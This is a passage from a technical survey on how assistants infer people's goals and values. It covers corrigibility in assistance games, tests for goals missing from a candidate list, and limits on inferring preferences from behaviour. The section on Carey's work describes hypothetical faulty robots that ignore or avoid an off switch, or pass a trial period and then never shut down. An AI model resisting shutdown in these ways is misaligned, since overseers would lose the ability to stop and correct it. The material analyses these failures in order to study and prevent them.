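*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how bad this failure can be. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games.) A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The gamble is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The person knows $\theta$, and a working robot can learn it from the person's instructions. But there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the robot calculates the gamble's worth as $2 + 52\theta$, which is 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so the faulty robot gambles whatever the person tells it, even if it learns $\theta$. The gamble then returns −50 in 5% of games, which is enough to make the expected result negative.

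Carey then adds an off switch and tries several ways of making it work:

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Best expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores it | Negative |
| The switch always works | Stops | 0.9 |
| The switch always works, but the robot can avoid the place where it applies | Avoids it | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a working robot | 0 |
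| As above, but shutting down earns what the robot would otherwise expect, and avoiding the switch costs a little | Stops | Positive |
| The same, but avoiding the switch gains a little | Avoids it | Negative |

The theorems about deference don't apply to the faulty robot, because they assume its posterior is correct. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem as the sign error.

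Carey also shows that a goal that is too coarse can defeat a safeguard proposed by Milli and colleagues. Under this safeguard, the robot obeys for a trial period and acts on its own inferences only if its model has predicted the person's orders well. Suppose the model treats two actions as one, and the robot always carries out the worse one. The person keeps ordering the better one, and the robot records a perfect prediction each time. If the better action is shutting down, the robot passes the trial and then never shuts down.

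### What the dispute is about

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, and its comments discuss Carey's criticism. One commenter, who advised on the essay, replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that as far as they know the researchers behind CIRL never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. The commenter accepts that the criticism matters once a robot is no longer uncertain. If it is certain that someone loves vanilla ice cream, a request for chocolate won't change what it serves, because it can explain the request as a bias. The essay also argues that strict deference isn't always desirable, since a robot that asks before picking up each mug is practically useless.

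The essay also shows that a small change in what people can say may restore deference. Suppose a game has 100 rounds and the robot proposes something harmful. If the person can only approve or switch the robot off, a robot that maximises the person's reward will ignore the off switch, because it might find something useful to do in the remaining 99 rounds. If the person can also say "wait" but chooses the switch, the robot can infer that nothing else it could do would help, so it has no reason to stay on.

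Nobody in this exchange defends relying on a correct list of goals. They disagree about whether to make the inference more robust, for example by including many different models of the person, or to add a way of stopping the robot that doesn't depend on inference. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that can override everything else and is simple enough for someone to verify its code. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it, even when its prior, reward and list of actions are wrong. Carey thinks an assistance game could include such a module, but the table shows how easily a badly chosen reward defeats one.

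*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can meet a standard set of requirements for accepting correction in every problem in a broad class. It proposes ranking separate objectives in a strict order, with safety above the task. A kitchen robot built this way would consider whether the person had told it to stop before considering whether they wanted tea, so its 99.9% confidence would not affect whether it stopped.

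## Noticing that no candidate fits, and what to do then

A robot that gives tea a probability of 99.9% has learned that tea explains the person's actions much better than pasta does, but tea may still explain them poorly. Checking this requires a test of fit, which compares the actions with what someone making tea would probably do.

### Testing the best candidate by itself

In the earlier example of the person sterilising baby bottles, each action has a probability of 0.2 if they want tea and 0.1 if they want pasta. A probability of 0.2 isn't low in itself. If people who want tea chose evenly among five actions at every step, each action they took would have a probability of 0.2, and the model would fit perfectly.

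Now suppose there are four possible actions at each step, and a tea drinker takes them with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. The person has taken the second most likely action ten times in a row. The chance that a tea drinker would never take the most likely action in ten steps is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million. The robot can therefore reject tea as the goal without knowing what the person is doing instead.

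Somebody has to decide how improbable the behaviour must be before the robot raises an alarm. With a threshold of 1% and 20 tasks a day, the robot would raise a false alarm about every five days even if all its models were correct.

### Adding "none of these" to the list

The robot can also treat a misfit as one more hypothesis. Suppose "none of these" gives each of the four actions a probability of 0.25 and has a prior of 0.05, while tea and pasta share the rest equally. After ten actions, the three hypotheses have these weights:

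$$\text{none: } 0.05 \times 0.25^{10} = 4.77 \times 10^{-8}$$
$$\text{tea: } 0.475 \times 0.2^{10} = 4.86 \times 10^{-8}$$
$$\text{pasta: } 0.475 \times 0.1^{10} = 4.75 \times 10^{-11}$$

Dividing by the total gives "none of these" a probability of 49% and tea 50%. Without that option, the robot would have given tea 99.9%. Each further action multiplies the odds of "none of these" over tea by 1.25, so "none of these" becomes more probable than tea at the eleventh action.

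This result depends on two numbers that the designer has to choose. One is the prior. The other is the baseline, meaning the probability that "none of these" gives to each action, which here depends on how many actions the designer thinks were possible. The table shows the probability of "none of these" after ten actions, with the probabilities under tea and pasta unchanged:

| Prior for "none of these" | Three possible actions | Four | Five | Ten |
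|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77% | 16% | 2% | below 0.1% |
| 5% | 95% | 49% | 10% | below 0.1% |
| 20% | 99% | 82% | 33% | below 0.1% |

More evidence eventually overcomes a low prior. With four possible actions, the probability of "none of these" passes one half at the eighteenth action if its prior is 1%, and at the twenty-eighth if its prior is 0.1%. But no amount of evidence makes up for a baseline that is too low. With five possible actions, "none of these" predicts the behaviour exactly as well as tea, so its probability never rises relative to tea's, and with ten it falls at every step.

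A uniform baseline over a kitchen's hundreds of possible actions is a poor choice, because the probability it gives each action depends on whether taking out any of six mugs counts as one action or six. A better baseline would be how often people take each action in this kitchen, whatever their goal. If taking out a baby bottle makes up 5% of all actions there but only 0.1% of the actions of people making tea, seeing it once favours "none of these" over tea by 50 to 1. This baseline requires records of ordinary kitchen activity, but not goal labels.

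### Reading β as confidence in the model

Another warning signal comes from the rationality coefficient. Instead of fixing β, the recognizer can infer it together with the goal:

$$P(G, \beta \mid O) \propto P(O \mid G, \beta)\,P(G, \beta)$$

If the person's actions look inefficient for every goal on the list, low values of β explain them best. A low β makes all actions almost equally likely, so the actions are then weak evidence about which goal is right.

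Suppose that at each step one action helps with tea, one helps with pasta, and two help with neither, and that an unhelpful action wastes one step. The robot thinks tea and pasta equally likely, and also thinks β equally likely to be 0 or 3. The person switches on the kettle, takes out a baby bottle, and takes out a pair of tongs:

| Latest action | Tea, if β is fixed at 3 | Tea, if the robot infers β | Probability that β is 3 |
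|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 95% | 79% | 65% |
| Baby bottle | 95% | 61% | 24% |
| Tongs | 95% | 52% | 5% |

If β is fixed, the bottle and the tongs make no difference, because they are equally unlikely under both goals. But if the robot infers β, the bottle and the tongs cancel most of what it concluded from the kettle.

However, the probability of tea only returns to its prior, which may be high. If the person makes tea on 90% of mornings, the robot will still give tea a 90% probability when their actions fit none of the candidate goals. To notice the misfit, the robot has to check the probabilities of β as well as those of the goals.

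Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, proposed reading β as a sign of how well the robot's model explains the person rather than how rational the person is. Their robot was a small drone crossing a room where someone was walking. It kept a probability for each of about ten values of β, and let these probabilities drift back towards equality so that older behaviour counted for less. When β was low, it predicted a wider range of positions for the person and planned its path accordingly.

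The experiment used 48 recorded walks by 16 people, replayed with a simulated drone, to compare inferred β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three versions performed similarly. When people walked around a coffee spill missing from the drone's map, the version that inferred β usually kept further away from them and arrived sooner. The last test came closest to the case of a missing goal, because people visited two known goals and then headed for one that wasn't on the list. Inferring β saved several seconds in that test but didn't improve safety, since the drone kept no further from people.

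Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, made the same kind of prediction about 300 times faster by simulating many possible walks in parallel on a graphics processor. Their system updates its predictions 125 times a second, and they tested it on a real robot moving among several people. The system still needs a finite list of goals, such as the locations of items in a grocery store, and updates a probability for each combination of goal and β value. With three values of β, the 1,024 breakfast tables would require 3,072 probabilities.

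### Demonstrations and pushes that a robot can't explain

A drone that doubts its predictions can keep its distance, but an assistant has to decide what to learn from the person. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applied the idea to a robot arm that carries a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's hypotheses were 19 ways of weighting three features: efficiency, closeness to the table, and distance from a laptop. It considered nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. (Because larger weights act like a larger β, the researchers fixed the overall size of the weights.)

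Twelve people guided the arm by hand to demonstrate what they wanted. The results show both when the signal works and when it fails:

- **Avoiding the laptop.** The robot knew this feature. Ten of the 12 demonstrations led it to the right weights with a high β. Using all 12 lowered the most probable β from about 100 to about 1, because two people had come too close to the laptop.
- **Keeping the cup away from one's body.** The robot had no such feature. It spread its belief almost evenly over all the weights and settled on the lowest values of β, as it should.
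- **The same aim from a different starting position.** Some people's paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was what they cared about.
- **Keeping the cup close to the table.** The robot knew this feature, but its model expected people to lower the cup immediately, and most lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, although all 12 together pointed to the right weights.

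The third result is more worrying for an assistant, because β stays high as long as the person sterilising bottles does only what someone making tea would also do, such as boiling water.

For pushes during a task, the robot needs an answer almost at once. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from how efficient the push was:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

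Here $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the weakest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ is how much people dislike effort. Suppose the robot's only known feature is height above the table, and the person twists the cup upright, which also lowers it a little. A gentle downward push would have lowered it just as much, so $\hat{\beta}$ is small. The researchers used practice pushes whose purpose they knew to estimate how likely a push with a given $\hat{\beta}$ is to concern a known feature. The robot then scales what it learns from each push in proportion to that likelihood.

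In a study with 12 participants, the robot's behaviour ended significantly closer to what people intended with this method than with a fixed β when they were correcting something outside the robot's model. When the correction was within the model, the two methods didn't differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning, such as less need to undo the effects of their own corrections. But they didn't feel that the robot understood the task any better. The robot had avoided learning something false, but it still couldn't represent an upright cup.

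### When a clumsy person and a missing goal look the same

A low β may mean that the goal is missing from the candidates, or that the person is tired, distracted or new to the kitchen. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a wrong set of hypotheses from a wrong model of how people act. Masters and Sardina want a recognizer that copes with irrational people, and they count behaviour as irrational if it is wasteful for every candidate goal. In their example, the candidates are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup, and the person heats the oven. They call this irrational because none of the three needs an oven, but the person might be acting sensibly towards a goal that isn't on the list, such as baking a cake.

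They prove that Ramírez and Geffner's formula handles such behaviour badly, because it makes the leading goal more probable when the person wastes the same number of steps whichever goal they have. Suppose that what the person has done adds no steps to the shortest plan for tea and two to the shortest plan for pasta. With $\beta = 1$ and equal priors, the formula gives tea a probability of 81%. If the person then wastes five steps, the extra steps become five for tea and seven for pasta, and the probability of tea rises to 88%. *Expecting the unexpected*, a later version of the work, adds that such effects may become noticeable only when the person is highly irrational.

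Their remedy has two parts. They make each goal's weight proportional to $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the extra cost, and they let β fall as the behaviour becomes more wasteful:

$$\beta = \left(\max_{G} \frac{\text{lowest cost of reaching } G}{\text{lowest cost of reaching } G \text{ via the observed actions}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly confidence drops. Before the wasted steps, the ratio for tea is 4/4, so β is 1 and tea gets 88%. Afterwards, the ratios are 4/9 for tea and 5/12 for pasta. With $\gamma = 2$, β falls to 0.20 and tea to 60%. The ranking of the goals never changes, so the robot's best guess stays the same, but it now has a reason to be cautious. Masters and Sardina suggest treating a large loss of confidence as a sign of possible deception, and it could also mean that the person's goal is missing from the candidates.

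Ordinary behaviour can also cause a false alarm. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* describes experiments in which observers often recognized a goal quickly and correctly from movements that were far from optimal, and were slower with optimal ones. If the inefficiency is a habit, learning the habit removes the false alarm. Elhadad and colleagues do this by training on demonstrations, and the score they use to rank goals could also test whether a goal fits the behaviour.

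The pattern of the errors contains information that β doesn't capture. Under the Boltzmann model, equally wasteful actions are equally probable, so a scattered sequence of them gives the same β as a consistent one. In the example with the bottle and the tongs, the person had two unhelpful actions available at each step. A clumsy tea drinker would choose between them more or less at random, while someone with another goal would have reasons for their choice. If the robot sorts the unhelpful actions into two kinds, and a clumsy person is equally likely to take either, the chance that eight in a row are of the same kind is 1 in 128. A consistent sequence could still be a habit, but clumsiness is a poor explanation for it.

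### Five ways to respond

Once it suspects that no candidate fits, an assistant can still do something useful. Each option needs something different from the person or the designer:

| Response | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | A person who is free to answer, and a question that allows unlisted answers | The choices offered leave out the real goal |
| Do only what can be undone | A model of which effects are reversible | An effect that matters is missing from the model |
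| Defer to the person | A person who has the time and knowledge to decide | They do all the work, or accept a wrong suggestion |
| Add goals or features | A source of new hypotheses, and more evidence | A new hypothesis fits by accident |
| Increase the person's influence | A record of their actions and what followed | They want fewer options |

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone should stop and ask when the most probable β is below a threshold for every hypothesis. Without such a signal, a recognizer may calculate almost no benefit from asking. Suppose, as before, that getting out the right things saves 30 seconds and getting out the wrong ones loses 20. If the recognizer gives tea a probability of 99.9%, an answer saves a twentieth of a second on average. If it gives "none of these" 49%, an answer saves about 10 seconds on average, even if the robot only uses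 it to stay out of the way. The wording also matters, because "What are you making?" lets the person name the missing goal, whereas "Tea or pasta?" offers only two wrong answers. Language model assistants that decide whether to ask by simulating replies have the same problem, because they can undervalue a question if the user's real meaning isn't among those they simulate.

When no candidate goal fits, a robot can limit itself to actions that can be undone. It might put a mug on the counter, since the person can put it back. But if it puts the mug on the rack with the sterilised bottles, removing the mug doesn't make the rack sterile again. A robot whose model doesn't include sterility would count this action as reversible, so the same omission that kept it from recognising the person's goal can also keep it from recognising the harm.

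An assistant can defer to a person by supplying evidence instead of a conclusion. *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 275 people who had to predict which of three ports a vessel was heading for. The recognizer was wrong in half of the six scenarios. Some participants saw its best guess with an explanation, some also saw probabilities, and the rest saw only the strongest evidence for and against each port. Participants who saw only the evidence predicted more accurately than those who saw just the best guess and explanation in three scenarios, and less accurately in the other three, which included the two simple ones. They followed the recognizer's mistakes less often, but also went wrong more often when it was right.

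The measure of evidence in this study is how much the observations have changed a goal's odds:

$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log \frac{P(G \mid O)\,/\,(1 - P(G \mid O))}{P(G)\,/\,(1 - P(G))}$$

This only compares a goal with the others on the list. For the person sterilising bottles, the odds of tea over pasta rose from even to 1,024 to 1, so the display would show ten bits of evidence for tea. To warn the person watching it that no listed goal fits, the display would also need a test of fit.

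**Adding goals or features.** Bobu and colleagues propose switching to a richer set of hypotheses when confidence in all the current ones is low. A goal recognizer could do this by drawing new goals from its proposal distribution. The number of hypotheses grows quickly as features are added. The scheme that gave 19 weightings of three features would give 58,025 weightings of ten. A richer space also makes the next misfit harder to detect, because almost any short sequence of actions may fit one of its hypotheses. Bobu and colleagues conclude that the robot then needs more data, with more variety, until no wrong hypothesis can explain all of it. Giving a low prior to goals made up to fit the latest actions also helps.

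**Increasing the person's influence.** *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* does without a list of goals altogether. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, meaning how much their actions affect what happens later. The measure is the mutual information between the person's current action $a$ and a future state $s^+$, given the current state $s$:

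$$I(a; s^+ \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}\right]$$

Suppose a trolley blocks one of two cupboards, so the person ends up at the other whichever way they turn. The mutual information between their choice and where they end up is then zero. If the robot moves the trolley and the person uses both cupboards equally often, the mutual information rises to one bit. Moving the trolley helps them whether they came for tea, pasta or baby bottles. The method adds up the mutual information over time, with later steps counting for less, and trains the assistant to maximise the total.

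The paper proves that greater empowerment raises a lower bound on the reward people receive on average. The proof assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, that they can eventually reach every state, that the assistant looks far enough ahead, and that people's rewards are spread evenly over all possible states. The guarantee therefore holds on average over everything anyone might want, and a particular person may still lose out. Empowerment also depends on how the person actually behaves, so someone who always does the same thing in a given situation has zero empowerment, however many options they have.

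The researchers tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, where the assistant worked with a simulated player trained to imitate people. The table shows average scores in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferring the player's reward | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

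The assistant that inferred rewards did about as well as random actions in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so these results don't show that empowerment beats good goal inference. No real people took part. The assistant also has to observe the person's actions, which may be difficult outside a game.

A person's goal may also be to give up options. The paper's example is a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them with fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that only maximised their influence might get in their way. Similarly, a robot that kept unlocking the cupboard would get in the way of someone who had locked the biscuits away to keep to a diet.

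## From a recognized goal to a person's values

Suppose a travel assistant correctly recognizes that someone is booking the cheapest flight to Lisbon. The fare is £60, but the airline charges £45 for a suitcase. Another airline charges £90 and carries a suitcase free, so anyone who brings one would save £15 by choosing it. The assistant doesn't know whether this person has a suitcase, or why they want the cheapest fare. There are at least four possible reasons:

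| Reason | What the person cares about | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Thrift (they have no suitcase) | Keeping money for other things | Finding low fares for later trips too |
| A mistake about the baggage charge | Keeping money for other things | Telling them about the charge before they pay |
| An employer's rule | Staying within the rule, and perhaps comfort when they are free to choose | Applying the rule to work trips only |
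| Habit | Perhaps just getting the booking done | Showing them an alternative now and then |

If all four reasons make the person equally likely to book this flight, the booking doesn't change the probability of any of them, so the assistant can be certain of the goal without having learned anything about the reason for it.

### What a goal is for, and how long it lasts

An instrumental goal is one that a person pursues as a means to something else, and a final goal is one they pursue for its own sake. Booking a cheap flight is instrumental to reaching Lisbon, which may be instrumental to seeing a sister graduate. The difference matters when circumstances change. If the sister sends a ticket, the person no longer needs a cheap flight, but an assistant that had mistaken booking one for a final goal would keep looking.

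How long a goal lasts doesn't show whether it is final or instrumental. Seeing the sister graduate is a final goal that ends with the ceremony, while following an employer's rule is an instrumental goal that may last for years. A long run of cheap bookings is therefore a stable pattern, but it doesn't show that the person values low fares.

### Why complete data would not be enough

An obvious hope is that more data and more computing would reveal the reason. In the essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines an assistant with unlimited computing and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The argument that it would still struggle to work out what the person wants goes like this:

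1. To do better than the person would do alone, the assistant has to know which of their choices are mistakes.
2. The table contains good choices and mistakes alike, and a model that predicts it perfectly will reproduce both.
3. The assistant therefore needs a separate model of human error.
4. Existing error models are very simple, and mostly add random noise to rational choice. People's real errors come from a tangle of interacting processes, and describing them is probably no easier than describing human behaviour completely.
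5. Researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but that can't help here, because accuracy doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

One reply is that the table also covers how people react to information. The assistant can look up whether this traveller would switch flights if somebody mentioned the £45 charge and, if so, conclude that the booking was a mistake. That works for the baggage charge, but the traveller might also switch after watching a clever advertisement or reading a frightening story about the airline. To count the first reaction as a correction and the others as manipulation, the assistant needs a view about good reasoning, which the table doesn't contain.

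Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. Finding the best fare for a trip someone has already decided on is probably narrow enough for these models, but advising them on whether to take the trip may not be.

### Different values, same behaviour

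Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove theorems that formalize a similar worry. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, for what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which maps a reward function to a policy $\pi$ that describes behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The learner knows the policy and the environment perfectly, and has to recover $p$ and $R$.

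Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. The one-line proof uses the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Acting on a guess is also risky. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever policy the assistant follows, for some reward function its regret (the reward it loses compared with the best policy) is at least half the largest possible.

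Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest program that outputs them. They prove that in any programming language where a few basic operations are short, three absurd explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one that fits:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the traveller |
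|---|---|---|
| Follows this policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | They want nothing, and book flights anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They want to do exactly what they do, and never make mistakes |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They dislike everything they do, and always choose the worst option |

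They also prove that reversing both the reward and the planner barely changes the complexity. A thrifty traveller who picks the option they like best books the £60 flight, but so does a traveller who wants to spend as much as possible and picks the option they like least. An assistant that inferred the second traveller's goal would buy the most expensive ticket it could find.

One step in the argument is only a conjecture that any sensible explanation of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that a sensible explanation has to specify the strength of every bias, and that people disagree about what counts as rational. But an explanation can be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, just as the laws of physics are complicated but much shorter than a list of everything that has ever happened. If that is true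 of the sensible explanation, simplicity might favour it over the three in the table. Simplicity still couldn't exclude the reversed traveller, because that part of the argument has a proof.

The best reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann themselves recommend, is to add an assumption, such as that people usually choose what they prefer. They call such assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want.

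### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly adds assumptions or new kinds of evidence. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much is missing by counting unknowns. With 10 situations and 3 actions, a policy consists of 20 independent numbers, but it takes 321 to describe the person's rewards, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much they discount the future. Knowing some of these helps to identify the others. If the assistant knows that the traveller has a suitcase and wants the lowest total price, it can infer from the £60 booking that they have a false belief about the charge. If it knows instead that they have read about the charge, it can use the same booking to learn something about what they want.

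An assistant can also ask the person questions instead of only observing them. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that produce identical records of a person but call for different actions. Any method that uses only the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds, because its chances of being right in the two can't add up to more than one. Longer records don't help, but a reliable statement from the person can. For example, the assistant could ask whether they are taking a suitcase. This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because their learner already knows how the person would answer every question. Treating the answer as reliable is one more assumption about the person, though often a reasonable one.

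*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) presents a method that learns the link between behaviour and reward from examples instead of assuming it. The guarantee holds only if new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the examples, including the same kinds of mistakes. To apply the method to flight bookings, somebody would first have to find out why a sample of travellers booked as they did, and the normative assumptions would then be in the way they found out.

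*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and decision errors together, in language models rather than people. This predicted new choices better than estimating preferences alone or assuming that the language models had the preferences the researchers intended. By Christiano's argument, though, better prediction alone can't show which part of a fitted model is the preference and which is the error. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives only bounds on how strongly an AI agent prefers one decision to another. Each environment where the agent has been observed can supply a lower bound, and the largest is the most informative.

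### How far a small modelling error can spread

An assistant that adopts a model of human behaviour, such as the Boltzmann model, will be at least slightly wrong about people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how wrong its conclusions about their rewards can then be. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. Let $f$ be the assumed model and $g$ the way the person really behaves. For $f$ to be $\epsilon$-robust, the central requirement is

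$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(R_1, R_2) \le \epsilon$$

In words, if the person's true reward is $R_2$ and the learner infers $R_1$, the two must be no more than $\epsilon$ apart. (The definition also requires that the same limit hold when the model is correct, that the person never follow a policy the model rules out, and that $f$ and $g$ differ.) The case against relying on such a model has three premises:

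1. No model of a person is exactly right.
2. If the model has the wrong discount factor (how much rewards count after each step of delay), or the wrong idea of what actions lead to, it is not $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5. This holds however small the error is, for the Boltzmann model, for perfect rationality and for many others.
3. If the model is continuous, as the Boltzmann model is, arbitrarily small differences in behaviour can separate reward functions that are almost 1 apart.

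A nearly correct model therefore doesn't guarantee nearly correct values. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, or unrelated. By their formula, the angle between these rewards is 60 degrees, while orthogonal rewards are 90 degrees apart, so the error is large, but smaller than the description suggests.

An example shows why the discount factor matters. Suppose the assistant assumes a factor of 0.99, but the traveller's true factor is 0.98. Any reward function can be altered by adding 9,900 for opening a certain web page and subtracting 10,000 for leaving it one step later. With a factor of 0.99, the later loss is worth 9,900 when the page opens, so the changes cancel and the assistant can't tell the altered reward function from the original. With a factor of 0.98, the loss is worth only 9,800, which leaves a bonus of 100 for visiting the page. That bonus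 could outweigh everything the traveller cares about. If the two factors were closer, larger numbers would have the same effect.

The result about the outcomes of actions applies to the baggage mistake, because an assistant that assumes the traveller knows about the charge is wrong about what they expect to happen when they book.

These are worst cases, and some of them do little harm. Suppose one traveller would pay a penny more to fly in the morning, another would pay a penny more to fly in the evening, and neither cares about anything else. With rewards in pounds and $\beta = 1$, the first chooses the morning flight 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. Their reward functions are at the maximum distance from each other, but an assistant that confused the two travellers would cost each of them a penny.

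The assistant could also consider fewer reward functions, for example only those that depend on price, travel time and baggage. This would exclude the bonus for visiting a web page. Skalse and Abate suggest this kind of restriction, but warn that the set must still contain the true reward function. This requirement is the closed-set assumption again.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give the most hopeful reply. They agree that small, carefully constructed biases can cause arbitrarily large errors, but prove that under certain assumptions the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Improving the model would then steadily improve the inference. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions, strong log-concavity, is hard to interpret and that nobody has shown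 it holds in typical cases. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the practical question as how far the model's error must fall before its inferences become accurate.

Skalse and Abate also prove that the Boltzmann model is robust exactly when the person behaves as a Boltzmann-rational person with a slightly different reward function would. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes an assumption of this kind about imperfect demonstrators. That assumption covers people who are slightly mistaken about their task and people whose $\beta$ differs from the assumed one. The baggage mistake may be too large for it, because someone who overlooks a £45 charge behaves like someone who doesn't mind paying it, and that is a big difference when the fares are £30 apart.

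In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that inference suffered far more from wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality than from the irrationality itself. In one case, a short-sighted person took a nearby reward because they couldn't see a better one further away, and the learner concluded that the nearby reward was almost as good. An assistant could make the same mistake about a traveller who reads only the first page of search results.

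### What past choices add

An assistant that sees many bookings can at least learn which goals a person tends to pursue. Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2021), in *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition*, run a landmark-based recognizer on past episodes and count how often it returns each goal. The prior is then

$$P(G) = \frac{k + C_G}{k\,|\mathcal{G}| + \sum_{G'} C_{G'}}$$

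where $C_G$ is the count for goal $G$ and $k$ keeps goals that haven't come up yet above zero. An episode counts only if the recognizer's answer included the true goal, so somebody has to supply the true goals.

The tests used simulated agents that pursued one favourite goal half of the time. In Blocks World, with a tenth of the actions visible, the learned prior raised accuracy from 22% to 44%. With every action visible, it lowered accuracy from 100% to 66%. Without a prior, the recognizer often returned several tied goals, and the prior sometimes broke the tie wrongly. The likelihood is also weak because it is the simple landmark score. A wrong goal with 11 of its 12 landmarks scores 0.92 against 1 for the true goal, so a prior that is 10% higher would rank it first. In the other three domains, accuracy with every action visible stayed at 100%.

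A prior of this kind describes a standing pattern, but not the reason for it. Suppose that on 20 past trips someone took the cheapest flight 14 times, the fastest four times and the most comfortable twice. With $k = 1$, the prior for the cheapest is 15/23, or 65%. Suppose also that all 14 cheap trips were for work and the other six were holidays. Separate priors would give the cheapest flight 88% for work trips but only 11% for holidays, where the fastest would have 56%. The single prior would therefore mislead the assistant on the next holiday, but the assistant can use separate priors only if someone has recorded which trips were for work.

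### Goals as predictions that someone can check

In the 1997 paper on adapting recognizers to individuals, Lesh proposes treating goals as verifiable predictions of behaviour rather than as mental states or explanations, which removes the need for labels. If a recognizer names the goal "compress all the large files" after six of 15 actions, its prediction is correct if the remaining nine complete that task. A program can check this on recordings of past behaviour. It gives the recognizer increasingly long portions of each recording until the recognizer names a goal, then tests whether the whole recording achieves that goal.

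With this test, a recognizer can learn what an individual usually wants without asking them. Lesh simulated people looking for a computer with certain properties, such as a lot of memory and no other users, and let the recognizer learn which of 15 properties each person cared about. After training on 60 or 100 past searches, it saved the simulated people twice as much work as any untrained version with a similar error rate.

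The test has weaknesses even as a test of prediction. A recognizer could score well by always naming something that the first action achieves, so Lesh allows only goals that are plausible ends in themselves. People also abandon tasks. When a simulated cook gave up halfway through 20% of the training tasks, the recognizer identified 63% of goals, down from 82%, although it never named a wrong one.

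For value inference, the proposal gives up the part that matters most. "They will book the cheapest flight" comes true for all four reasons, so a recognizer could have a perfect record and know nothing about which one applies. It would also count the baggage mistake as a success. But the same idea can be extended to predictions about what the person would do if something changed:

| Change | Thrift | Mistake | Employer's rule | Habit |
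|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant mentions the £45 charge | Same choice | Switches | Same choice | Same choice |
| The trip is a holiday | Same choice | Same choice | May switch | Same choice |
| The website no longer lists the cheapest flight first | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice | Takes whatever comes first |

Each change separates one reason from the others, and somebody can check the result. Inferring the person's values from these reactions still requires a normative assumption, for example that a choice made after learning about the charge reflects their wishes better than one made before.

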